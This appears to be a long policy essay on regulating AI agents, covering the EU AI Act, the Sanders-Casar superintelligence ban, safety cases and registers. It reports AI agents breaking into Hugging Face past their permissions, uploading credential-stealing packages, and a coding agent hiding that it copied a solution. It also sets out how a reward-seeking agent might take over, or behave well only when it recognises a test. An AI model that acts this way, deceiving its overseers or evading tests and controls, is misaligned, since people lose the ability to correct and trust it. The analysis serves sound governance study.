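*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) is the most thorough legal analysis of how the Act applies to agents. It introduces the subject with an Anthropic experiment in which the company's model Claude ran a vending machine in its office. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to staff who asked, and promised to deliver products in person. A later version at the *Wall Street Journal* lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation.

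Most agents easily meet the Act's definition of an AI system. The high-risk duties would not apply to the vending agent, because selling snacks is not a high-risk use. They would apply if an employer used the same agent, unchanged, to choose which job applicants to interview.

Gardhouse and colleagues describe draft guidelines from May 2026 that partly close this gap. A general-purpose system will count as high-risk unless its provider limits its purpose and consistently excludes high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer will not be enough if the same materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. This makes it harder for a provider to market an agent as able to do anything while disclaiming its high-risk uses.

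The Act also anticipates some changes by users. If an electricity company turns a general-purpose agent into a high-risk system, the company becomes its provider, with a provider's duties. The original supplier must then help with documents and testing, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change. On paper, these rules cover the case of the technician who connects the forecaster to the switches fairly well.

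However, the 2026 amendments also narrow what counts as a safety component. Under them, a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property; automation or efficiency alone is not enough. A supplier that marketed the grid switcher purely as a way to save money could argue that it was not high-risk. The 2024 definition also covered components whose failure would endanger people, and the argument would probably fail that test.

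Even when an agent is clearly high-risk, several duties suit it badly. The table summarises the difficulties that Gardhouse and colleagues identify.

| Duty | Who has it | Difficulty with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Manage risks throughout the system's life (Article 9) | Provider | Covers only risks that design or technical information can reasonably reduce |
| Make human oversight possible (Article 14) | Provider | Assumes that people can follow events in time and stop the system in a safe state |
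| Achieve suitable accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | Provider | Many tasks have no single correct answer |
| Monitor the system, keep logs and assign competent overseers (Article 26) | Deployer | Asks little of whoever grants the agent its tools and permissions |

The agent that deleted a shop's only copy of last year's orders illustrates the problem with Article 14. Even if the owner had pressed a stop button a second later, the orders would still have been gone.

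Gardhouse and colleagues consider Article 14 naive for this reason. But a requirement that an agent cannot meet is not necessarily a mistake. If nobody can build a hiring agent that people can oversee effectively, a strict reading of the article would keep such agents out of hiring. This would be a limited form of the restriction on agency that no general law imposed when Muse and Dots appeared. However, the article requires oversight only "as appropriate and proportionate", so authorities could read it much more leniently.

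The light duties on deployers are harder to defend. A deployer decides whether an agent can only read a database or also change it, and this may affect the danger more than anything the provider does. Gardhouse and colleagues also note that companies that make tools for agents often fit none of the Act's main roles, so the law reaches them mostly through their contracts with companies that do.

### What the Code of Practice adds

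The EU addresses agents most closely in a voluntary document, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Published in July 2025, it explains how makers of the most capable models can meet their legal duties. By mid-2026, 24 companies had signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta, which sells Muse, refused, but the Act still applies to any model Meta offers in the EU.

Signatories must assess four dangers in every such model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They must test the model in ways that bring out its abilities, including with the tools and scaffolds that people may attach to it, so testing only its answers to single questions would not be enough. Under the Code, companies should also consider whether models might collude with other AI systems, as the agents did in the break-in.

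The Code is much less definite about what to do next. Companies choose the safeguards they consider appropriate and justify the choice. The Code's examples include ways to identify agents and to make a model's reasoning easier to understand, but none is compulsory. Gardhouse and colleagues find nothing in the Code about emergency stops for agents. The 2026 amendments state that following the Code does not bring a presumption of conformity with the Act, although Gardhouse and colleagues write that it does. Companies may still rely on an approved code to show that they comply.

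Someone also has to check the companies' reasoning. In late 2025 the AI Office had about 125 staff, whose work ranged from robotics to law. METR had 30, who worked almost entirely on the risks of agents. METR paid its technical staff $200,000 to $340,000 a year, while the AI Office's senior technical posts paid $52,000 to $109,000.

### Do legal definitions miss what makes an agent dangerous?

Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that the problem starts with definitions. They compared eleven official and corporate descriptions of agents with technical documents from six developers. In their view, the descriptions focus on how agents appear to behave, using words such as "reason", "decide" and "levels of autonomy". The descriptions neglect the engineering that lets an agent act, including its instructions, the loop that runs it, its permissions and the limits of its sandbox.

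Much of this criticism is correct about the Act's wording. Nothing in the Act's definition reflects that models can be connected to tools. Two other EU documents are worse, because they reserve the term "agentic AI" for several agents working together. One is from the European Data Protection Supervisor and the other is a Commission report. Under their usage, the short program that repaired the shop's website would not qualify, because it ran one model in a loop.

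The survey also contains counterexamples, since the British, New Zealand and New South Wales descriptions all mention tools. Osmond and Jego's own proposed definition refers to "autonomously perceiving context, planning, and executing multi-step actions". This is largely the vocabulary they object to, which suggests that it is hard to describe an agent without saying what it appears to do.

Some of their technical claims go too far. They say autonomy is not a matter of degree, because a system either runs in a loop or does not. Yet a dot that compares prices by itself and asks before it buys has less autonomy than one that also spends the money, and a regulator could reasonably treat them differently. They also write that instructions and permissions strictly limit what an agent does, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face got past both. A regulator who inspected only permissions would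 also have missed the training that had rewarded similar behaviour.

A definition mainly determines who the rest of the law applies to. A vague one is acceptable if the Act's later provisions deal with tools and access, and some do, such as the Code's rule on testing with scaffolds. Osmond and Jego give the example of a company that takes a downloadable model, puts it in a loop and lets it write to a live database. The company is probably the provider of the new system, which partly settles who is responsible, though Osmond and Jego say the Act has no clear answer. Unless the use is high-risk, however, a provider has few duties, and the Act puts very few requirements on the decision to grant write access.

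### Stretching the Act to cover a break-in

There is a good case for leaving the engineering out, because a law that names few designs can cover ones its drafters never imagined, if officials and courts read it with its purpose in mind. The drafters of 2021 did not picture a thousand agents attacking a website, but nobody had to amend the definition of an AI system when agents came into use.

The Hugging Face break-in tested how far such a reading can go. Makers of systemic-risk models must report "serious incidents" to the AI Office. The Act defines the term only for AI systems, and its list includes deaths, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and serious harm to property. A break-in at a company that hosts AI models doesn't clearly fit any of these, because "property" seems to mean physical things.

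The Commission's guidelines fill the gap by including serious cybersecurity breaches, such as cyberattacks and a model copying its own weights. The Institute for Law & AI finds this convincing because EU courts consider a provision's aims as well as its words. OpenAI did report the incident to the AI Office.

California's law is more precise, which made it worse for this purpose. It generally covers a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, so it often wouldn't cover a similar break-in. The state is now considering amendments.

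But a company cannot be sure how broadly a court would read the EU Act, and may prefer the narrow reading. In May 2026 OpenAI's agents flooded a software package registry with hundreds of uploads, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office. The Commission's guidelines bind neither companies nor courts, so it is uncertain whether OpenAI had to report the incident.

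The Act's scope is an even firmer obstacle, because its rules for models mostly depend on a company placing the model on the EU market. OpenAI never intended to sell the research model that did most of the damage in July. A court could read "property" broadly enough to include a company's servers and data, but it would find it much harder to treat a model that nobody can buy as a product on the market. The clearest reason the duty applied is that some of the agents were running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released on 9 July, two days before the attack on Hugging Face's systems began.

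## Proposals to ban AI systems by their traits

A ban on building a system would apply long before the system reached a market, so it would cover the research model that OpenAI never intended to sell. In 2024 five researchers in AI and law proposed such a ban for agents that plan far ahead. In September 2026 two members of the United States Congress introduced a bill to outlaw both superintelligence (AI that surpasses people at most mental work) and systems whose traits might lead to it.

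### Agents that plan far ahead

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that governments should not permit developers to build "sufficiently capable" long-term planning agents. These are algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer whichever plan they expect to serve a given goal better over a long period. The main example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning to collect rewards over a long time. Co-author Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues later hoped that policymakers would favour Scientist AI. The 2024 proposal would instead forbid one dangerous class of system and leave developers free to choose among the rest.

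The argument for the ban starts from the fact that people can withhold an agent's reward. An agent that pursues only reward then has a reason to take that power away from them, if it gets the chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent earns one point for each day's work that people approve, and that they approve nine days in ten. It could instead spend five days taking over the system that awards the points and then collect one every day. If the attempt fails, people shut the agent down and it gets nothing. With a probability *p* of success and a plan covering *T* days, it can expect

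```
obeying:      0.9 × T
taking over:  p × (T − 5)
```

If *p* is 0.95, the agent earns 27 points over 30 days by obeying and about 24 by taking over. Over a year, it earns about 329 points by obeying and 342 by taking over. If *p* is 0.8, it earns more by obeying over any period. The agent is dangerous only if it both plans far ahead and is good at taking over, so the ban needs to include both conditions.

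The same calculation explains why testing might fail. During a test, people are watching and can switch the agent off, so *p* is close to zero. An agent that would take over later, given a real opportunity, will still obey if it recognises the test. The testers could offer it a real opportunity, but then the test might cause the disaster. Cohen and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare for AI systems that "cannot be safely tested". *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) adds that an agent might behave well until a set date, or misbehave only when its supervisors are not paying attention.

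One weakness of this argument is its assumption that the agent pursues reward. Today's models learn first from human writing and then from rewards, and they may simply pick up habits that happened to earn reward, without making a calculation like the one above. The tests of 2026 also uncovered a great deal of bad conduct, including the Hugging Face break-in and Claude Mythos 5's attacks on real organisations, both of which began in tests. Either those models recognised the tests and did not hide their misconduct from the testers, or they did not recognise them and the tests worked as intended.

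An experiment by peralice in 2026 also supports the argument. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut far less often when its prompt mentioned a benchmark, while the previous version's behaviour hardly changed. If newer models are generally more sensitive to signs of a test, testing will become less informative, as Cohen and colleagues expect. But the experiment covered only one task, and the model may simply have learned that benchmarks penalise shortcuts, which wouldn't require a long-term plan.

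Results from current models cannot refute the argument, because it concerns "sufficiently capable" agents, and its supporters can always say the danger will appear in the next generation. A regulator might still accept the argument as a reason for caution, but would then have to decide where the ban begins before any system has failed a test.

Cohen and colleagues propose mandatory reporting and controls on production, including strict control of the resources needed to build these agents, which in practice are mostly chips and large pretrained models. An inspector could learn from a developer's training code, for example, how long the tasks last and what earns a reward. This makes a long-term planning agent easier to recognise than most of the things the American bill would ban. But developers have gradually lengthened their training tasks since about 2024, so someone would have to choose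 the length at which planning becomes "long-term". Officials would also have to judge the agent's capability before it exists. They would probably use training computation as a stand-in, which would have the same weaknesses as the EU's threshold.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026, eight days after OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face break-in. They introduced it on 23 September (S. 5493 in the Senate).

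The bill permanently bans superintelligence, which it defines in two ways: a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). An early summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower threshold for the first definition, covering systems that "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks.

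The small difference between the summary's definition and the bill's could decide whether a product is legal. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day of the announcement. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that equals human reasoning. By that description, Astra might have met the summary's definition but not the bill's.

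Work on advanced AI would also stop until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. "Advanced" means trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, whatever the design, so a company training a Scientist AI at full scale would have to stop too. Afterwards, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that they would have to submit their plans before development and get approval before releasing anything to the public. A board of experts would advise the department.

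The bill also bans systems with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Del Schlangen explains in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI for What Tomorrow's AI Might Do*, a November 2026 article in the libertarian magazine Reason, that this means a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and that the bill lists six. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays any of them, and a company's use of its own system counts as deployment. The table gives five of the six, with the evidence an inspector might look for.

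| Trait | Kind of fact | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research or greatly accelerating it | Capability | A company's progress with and without the system |
| Getting past restrictions to hack into computers | Capability | Hacking exercises |
| Helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Capability | Trials that compare people with and without the system |
| Deceiving people | Capability or conduct | Transcripts, tests and internal readouts |
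| Modifying its own functions | Partly design | The surrounding code and its permissions |

By itself, "could lead to" would cover nearly anything that makes AI better, including a longer memory. The list makes the standard more definite, and inspectors don't have to forecast the route to superintelligence, because the drafters have already made one forecast for all later systems. But that forecast may be wrong. Deception, for example, is a doubtful precursor, since GPT-3 could write a convincing lie in 2020 and was far from superintelligent. The ability to help with biological weapons would be a good reason to restrict a system even if it did not lead to superintelligence.

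The penalties in Sanders and Casar's summary include the "corporate death penalty", which *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Ganglani, 2026) describes as a court order to dissolve the business. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. According to Reason, a reckless violation is enough. By comparison, the maximum fine under the EU AI Act is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to Ganglani.

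The bill had not become law by early December 2026. An Associated Press report in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), called it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies support it. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The campaign group ControlAI has drafted a similar law for Britain, the *UK ASI Draft Bill*, which would prohibit superintelligence and monitor and restrict its precursors.

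### Looking for three of the traits

Suppose the new department sends an inspector to Anthropic to decide whether its 2026 models can automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason reports that METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for more than half of the increase, the pace without AI would have been below 1.5. By this rough estimate, AI raised the pace by more than a third, and the inspector would have to decide whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research.

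The estimate also describes a whole company, with its staff, its chips and many copies of its models working at once. An inspector with one model and a test computer could not reproduce those conditions. The word "automate" is also hard to apply. If it means doing some of the research without a person, ordinary coding assistants have the trait. If it means doing all of it, a company could escape the ban by leaving one important decision to its staff.

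An inspector who looks for the capacity to deceive will find it in any good language model, because a model that can write a swindler's letter for a novel could send the same letter to a real pensioner. To avoid banning them all, the inspector might count only deception that nobody requested. In Anthropic's audit, for example, a coding agent did not tell its user that it had copied a finished solution. One confirmed case like that could be enough to classify Mythos 5 as deceptive. But if the inspector finds no such case, the model might be honest, or it might have recognised that it was being tested. Cohen and colleagues' argument about testing applies to deception more directly than to any other trait on the list.

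Whether a system can modify its own functions depends mostly on the software around the model, called the scaffold. A language model does not normally change its own weights while it answers questions. But if the scaffold is allowed to rewrite the instructions the model reads at each step, or to start a new training run, the system as a whole can change how it works. An inspector could check this fairly quickly by reading the code and its permissions, but a user could change the result soon afterward by granting one more permission.

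Because one trait is enough for a ban, small errors in these judgements add up. Suppose each of six tests wrongly finds its trait in 5% of harmless systems, and the errors are independent. A harmless system would then have a 0.95⁶, or about 74%, chance of passing all six, so the department would mistakenly ban about a quarter of harmless systems. The rule also makes dangerous systems harder to miss. If a system had all six traits and each test independently detected its trait half the time, all six would miss it only once in 64 times. Which effect matters more depends on how many dangerous systems there are, and on whether a mistaken ban delays a company by a few months or puts it out of business.

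### Current models and the sponsors' own words

In Reason, Schlangen mainly objects that the bill would outlaw AI that the leading laboratories are developing today. When Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, they said in a press release that current models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list of banned traits, so if the sponsors described the models correctly, it would be illegal to possess one of those models.

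Ganglani writes that nothing on the market meets the bill's definition of superintelligence, but a model can have a precursor trait without being superintelligent. He too thinks working engineers should worry more about the precursors, because that category is much vaguer.

A defender of the bill can reply that its sponsors meant it to cover products already in use, since they gave the abilities of current models as a reason for the law. Sanders told reporters that if the industry's leaders acknowledge that they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. Someone who agrees with him will not object that the ban covers existing products.

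The reply is consistent, but if the proposed department applied the traits strictly, it might have almost nothing to charter. A model that is good enough at biology to find new drugs may also be able to help design a weapon. Yet a pause that ends when rules are ready makes sense only if some advanced systems will be legal afterwards, and Casar says he looks forward to medical breakthroughs from AI.

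The sponsors may expect companies to remove dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, since their summary has the agency supervise the removal. But Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quotes a statement from Sanders's office that the bill would outlaw systems with such capabilities. Hacking ability would also be difficult to remove, because a model that can find a security flaw to repair it can usually find one to exploit it.

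Defenders also reply that laws often use categories that need expert judgement. American law requires a new medicine to be safe and effective without setting a numerical threshold for either, and officials decide case by case with advice from specialists. The AI department and its board could interpret "greatly accelerate" the same way. Lawmakers have also banned products by their features before. The federal assault weapons ban of 1994 covered some guns by name and others by combinations of features, such as a pistol grip and a bayonet mount on a rifle with a detachable magazine.

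The gun ban is an awkward precedent for defenders of trait-based AI bans. Inspectors could see a bayonet mount, but manufacturers removed it and sold nearly the same rifle. The AI traits are hard to detect but much more closely tied to the danger, so a developer who really removed a model's ability to help with biological weapons would make the model safer.

The comparison with medicines supports a licensing system better than it supports a criminal offence. A drug company learns the regulator's decision before it sells the product, and nobody goes to prison over an honest disagreement about effectiveness. Under the bill, developers could commit a crime by ignoring a serious risk that their model has a banned trait, even when experts disagree about what counts as having it. American courts can strike down a criminal law if it is too vague for people to know what it forbids. The department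 could reduce the problem by publishing tests and ruling on individual systems in advance, but until it did, cautious developers would have to guess whether the ban covered their systems.

Some critics agree with much of the bill. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who called for an AI agency in Senate testimony in 2023, is open to a temporary pause, even one lasting several years. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) objects to making the ban permanent and to the United States acting alone. He wrote on the day of the announcement, before the sponsors released the text, so his objections do not concern the wording of the traits. According to Roll Call, the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, also credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

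### Capabilities instead of designs

Most of the traits in the table describe what a system does or can do, so any of the supposedly safer designs could have them. If the predictor in LawZero's toxin example could also answer questions about chemical weapons, it might have the weapons trait even though it has no goals. The company could argue that the guardrail, which withholds such answers, is part of the system. The department would then have to decide whether to judge the network alone or with its guardrail. A weight-sparse model that could help design such weapons would be as illegal as an ordinary model with the same ability, even if inspectors could read its circuits.

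Officials have less need to settle whether a design reduces harm if they ban systems that can help with weapons or break-ins, because such help is close to the harm itself. They don't have to choose between predictors and agents, but it is harder for them to recognize which systems to ban. As with interpretability audits, finding no such ability is weak evidence that a system lacks it, because someone may later write a better scaffold that brings it out.

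Developers would also find it harder to know in advance whether they were complying. They can choose a network's depth and number of connections before training, but they cannot simply choose to make it bad at hacking, because hacking ability can come with general programming skill. A company might start training a model it believed to be legal and find three months later that it had a banned one. Improvement alone can make a legal system illegal under such a ban, whereas the concern with designs is whether a safe property lasts as systems improve.

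Unlike most of the EU Act's duties, the ban on possession extends to users. It would cover a hobbyist who downloads a model and gives it the power to rewrite its own instructions, but the department could not inspect every copy of a downloadable model. It would have even less control over foreign competitors, so the sponsors want international agreements and export controls to deal with them. Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. He replies that a voluntary system in which companies set their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

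### Banning recursive self-improvement

In November 2026 Casar suggested a narrower law. "Ban RSI," he wrote on X, referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, which then does the same. In an interview released on 11 November, he called a "skinny bill" on the subject an important priority for the next Congress and thought it might attract Republican support. Representative Ro Khanna had already announced a separate package of AI legislation. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) describes the package's limit on recursive AI as temporary.

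The worry is that AI development could outpace regulation. Suppose a company needs 12 months to build a new model, and each model lets it build the next in 80% of the time the previous one took. The second model takes 9.6 months and the third about 7.7. Ten generations take under 54 months instead of 120, and the total stays below 60 months however many generations follow. Chip shortages, or experiments that take a fixed time, would slow this acceleration well before it reached that limit. Even so, several generations could pass in the two years a regulator might need to write a rule.

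A ban on recursive self-improvement could help even if nobody knew which design was safer, because it would give inspectors and researchers more time to study each generation of systems. It would also affect relatively few organisations at first, since training a leading model takes a lot of computing power. The main difficulty is defining what would be banned. When an interviewer asked Casar how the ban would work, he pointed to the larger bill, but Reason notes that this bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. The closest it comes is the trait about automating or greatly accelerating research.

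Companies already use AI for many parts of AI development. An engineer may ask a model to find a mistake in the training code, or a group of agents may run a hundred experiments overnight and recommend one change. In the most extreme case, a system would choose the changes, train its successor and deploy it without human approval. Ganglani counts even automated hyperparameter search, in which software tries different training settings, as a weak form of self-improvement. A ban on self-improvement that covered the engineer's question would stop most modern AI research, while a ban limited to systems that train and deploy their successors on their own might not affect any company until very late.

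Lawmakers could instead base the ban on how a company works. For example, they could forbid large training runs unless a named person had approved the changes and understood the reasons for them. An inspector could compare the approvals with records of the computers used, but could not tell from a complete set of signatures whether anyone had read the changes. Such a rule would not require anyone to find a trait inside a model, but it would depend on people having time to understand what they approve.

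## Rules that do not depend on picking the safer design

Regulators of chemical plants have argued about safer designs for much longer than regulators of AI, and some settled on a compromise that doesn't require them to favour a design or list banned traits. The argument dates to 1974, when an explosion at a plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. The plant held a large quantity of hot cyclohexane, a liquid about as flammable as petrol, and much of it escaped through a broken pipe.

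Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the chemical company ICI, argued in a 1977 lecture that "what you don't have, can't leak". Engineers usually made a dangerous process safer by adding alarms and valves. Kletz wanted them to ask first whether they could keep less of the dangerous material, use a milder one, or run the process at a lower temperature. Engineers call the result inherently safer technology. It appeals for much the same reason as an AI without goals, which is that it removes or reduces the hazard itself, so safety depends less on alarms that can fail.

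A safer process can move the hazard somewhere else. Suppose a waterworks disinfects its supply with chlorine gas from a large tank. A leak could kill people downwind, so the works switches to bleach, and its neighbours are safer. But bleach is mostly water, so the works needs many more lorry deliveries. The factory that makes the bleach also needs chlorine, so people in another town may now live near a large chlorine tank.

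Sometimes a change in design moves a hazard and nobody can tell where it has gone. In the 1930s refrigerator makers began to replace toxic gases such as sulphur dioxide with CFCs, which don't burn and do little harm when inhaled. Chemists took about four decades to work out that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer.

Since 2008, New Jersey has required every plant covered by its chemical accident law to analyse safer processes. The owner decides which to adopt but must give reasons for rejecting the others. Officials need to know enough to recognise a bad reason, but not the best way to run each plant. Reading the analyses of similar plants helps them judge the reasons owners give.

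The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has tried to do the same nationally, with less success. In January 2017 it adopted a requirement that companies analyse alternatives, which it repealed in 2019. In 2024 it adopted a new version that would also require some plants to install at least one extra safeguard. In March 2025, under another administration, it announced that it would reconsider that version, and in 2026 it was working on a narrower replacement. Companies have not had to comply with either version, because neither has reached its compliance date.

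An AI version of the New Jersey rule would be easy to write. The supplier of the automatic grid switcher would have to explain why its product operates the switches itself instead of recommending what to do, and why it needs permission to operate all of them. Officials could judge the answers without a theory of agency. But an AI developer asked to compare its model with a goal-free predictor would have to guess, because it can't look up the properties of each the way the owner of a waterworks can for chlorine and bleach. The rule would probably work best for permissions and scaffolds, which developers understand fairly well, and worst for the choice between kinds of network.

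### Arguing that a system is safe

If a harm is too rare to measure directly under a performance rule, a company can present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people. The public inquiry wanted operators to identify their own hazards rather than just follow detailed equipment rules.

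Preparing a safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious fire hazards, partly because the people preparing it assumed the plane must be safe because of its long service record.

AI companies have started to write similar documents. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a catastrophe. Anthropic published it, with an internal review and one by METR, as practice for obligations it might later have under its own safety policy.

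METR has since reviewed other parts of Anthropic's case. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the report does not adequately support this claim. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version afterwards.

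The October 2026 review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, also of METR, is more useful to a regulator because the reviewers accepted Anthropic's conclusion but credited the models' limited abilities more than Anthropic's safeguards or training. A safety argument based on limited abilities may hold only until the next release, whereas a model that is safe because it was trained well may have a safe successor.

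The reviewers were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. A company whose methods would miss a higher risk would report a low risk either way, so the report is limited evidence that the risk is low. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied. A regulator who had only the published report would therefore have overestimated the monitoring.

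Under a safety-case rule, officials don't have to decide which design is safer, but they do have to decide whether the company's tests could have exposed an unsafe system. They can do this for some harms. For example, an agency could run an AI system that switches power lines in a simulator, using recordings of past storms and a few faults that the supplier hasn't seen. Nobody has a comparable test for hidden goals.

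### Covering companies instead of models

A rule of this kind must also specify who has to write a safety case. Most proposals have based this on the amount of computation used to train a model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) suggests basing it on a fact about the company instead, such as its annual spending on AI research and development.

Their main example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. At about the same time, OpenAI released o1, which reinforcement learning and longer reasoning had made better at mathematics and programming. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models in those subjects, although it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

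In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ operations to train, in many cases far less. SB 1047's threshold would have missed these models, which, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), include some that advanced the frontier.

Computation is also hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include failed training runs or the work of generating artificial training data. If a model keeps learning after its release, all of its use might count as training. A legislature would have to answer these questions in law and keep updating the answers. A company's research budget is easier to measure, because accountants already know how to add it up.

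Another advantage of covering the company is that its duties can extend to things that are not properties of any model, such as protecting secret algorithms or watching for sabotage by staff. These duties could also have applied to OpenAI's unreleased research model. METR has already tried a review on this scale in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assesses the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. All four companies participated.

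Spending is still only a proxy for danger, and rules based on it would miss a small company that runs a downloaded model in a loop and connects it to a hospital's database. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this, since they propose company-based rules only for the most advanced systems and expect other laws to cover particular uses. They also take no position on what the rules should require. They argue that perhaps the main purpose of regulation at present is to find out how large the risks are, so their proposal largely postpones choosing between designs while officials collect evidence.

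### Registers, licences and better officials

*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes a fairly undemanding way to collect some of that evidence. Developers would have to register their most advanced models with the government and disclose each model's size and training data, the tests they had run, and what they knew about its abilities and risks. The information would be confidential, and developers would not have to run any particular test or meet any standard.

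Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, much as employers check that a new employee is allowed to work in the country. If officials suspended a model's registration, an electricity company could no longer lawfully use it in its grid switcher, even if the supplier was abroad. Hadfield calls this an "off-switch". She proposes a similar register for agents, so that anyone harmed by an agent can find a person or company to sue.

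A register collects knowledge that is scattered among developers. If one developer reports that its model can do something dangerous, officials can ask the others whether they have looked for it. A register cannot supply what the developers don't know, although officials could still use an honest "we have not tested this" to decide what research to fund. The off-switch also works only if a model has buyers who check its registration, and OpenAI's research model had no buyers.

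Hadfield goes further in a proposal she developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, for what they call regulatory markets. The government would set an outcome, for example that a model must not make it easier for a terrorist to produce a biological weapon than existing methods do. Licensed private firms would compete to turn this outcome into tests and requirements, and each AI company would choose one of these firms as its regulator. The government would supervise the firms and could withdraw a firm's licence if its methods didn't achieve the outcome.

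AI companies might choose the most lenient firm. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated the mortgage securities they sold, and the agencies gave many bad securities top ratings. Supervision can prevent this if officials can tell which firms do well. For self-driving cars, they could compare accident rates fairly soon. For biological weapons, a firm with useless tests might have the same perfect record for years as a firm with excellent ones.

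Under any of these methods, officials need to understand the registrations they read and the testing they supervise. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) would make this the priority. They want governments to avoid restrictive rules for now, but to spend almost without limit on expertise, secure testing facilities and access to information. They reason that if AI might change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing can still be worth the money.

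They give two reasons for starting with the officials. Recruiting experts and building secure facilities take years, so a government that waits for clear danger will be too late. Rules are also hard to change once they exist. In 1992 the United States passed a law on home recording that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. A larger staff of experts, by contrast, is useful whichever design turns out to be safer.

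This advice is sensible if there is time to follow it. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that preparation may no longer be enough if transformative AI is imminent and serious risks to public safety are appearing. They published the essay in April 2026, three months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Officials would have to decide whether an incident like that meets the condition. Even without having to predict which design is safer, they would need to judge when preparation is no longer enough, and people who disagree about the danger will disagree about that too.

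### The White House Accord

The United States has adopted a voluntary version of several of these ideas. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

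The first deadlines followed a meeting between the companies and the administration's AI task force (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The dates for control standards and board reviews fall in January, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, so the companies will choose their auditors before they have agreed on the standards. Financial auditors check a company's books against accounting rules that took decades to develop, but an AI auditor hired in December will have very little in the way of established standards to check against.

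Another question is who checks the auditors, which Desai (2026) raises in *Schellman CEO*, an article about a "giant loophole" in the deal. Her firm sells accredited audits of AI systems and would gain if only accredited firms could do the work, but the question is fair.

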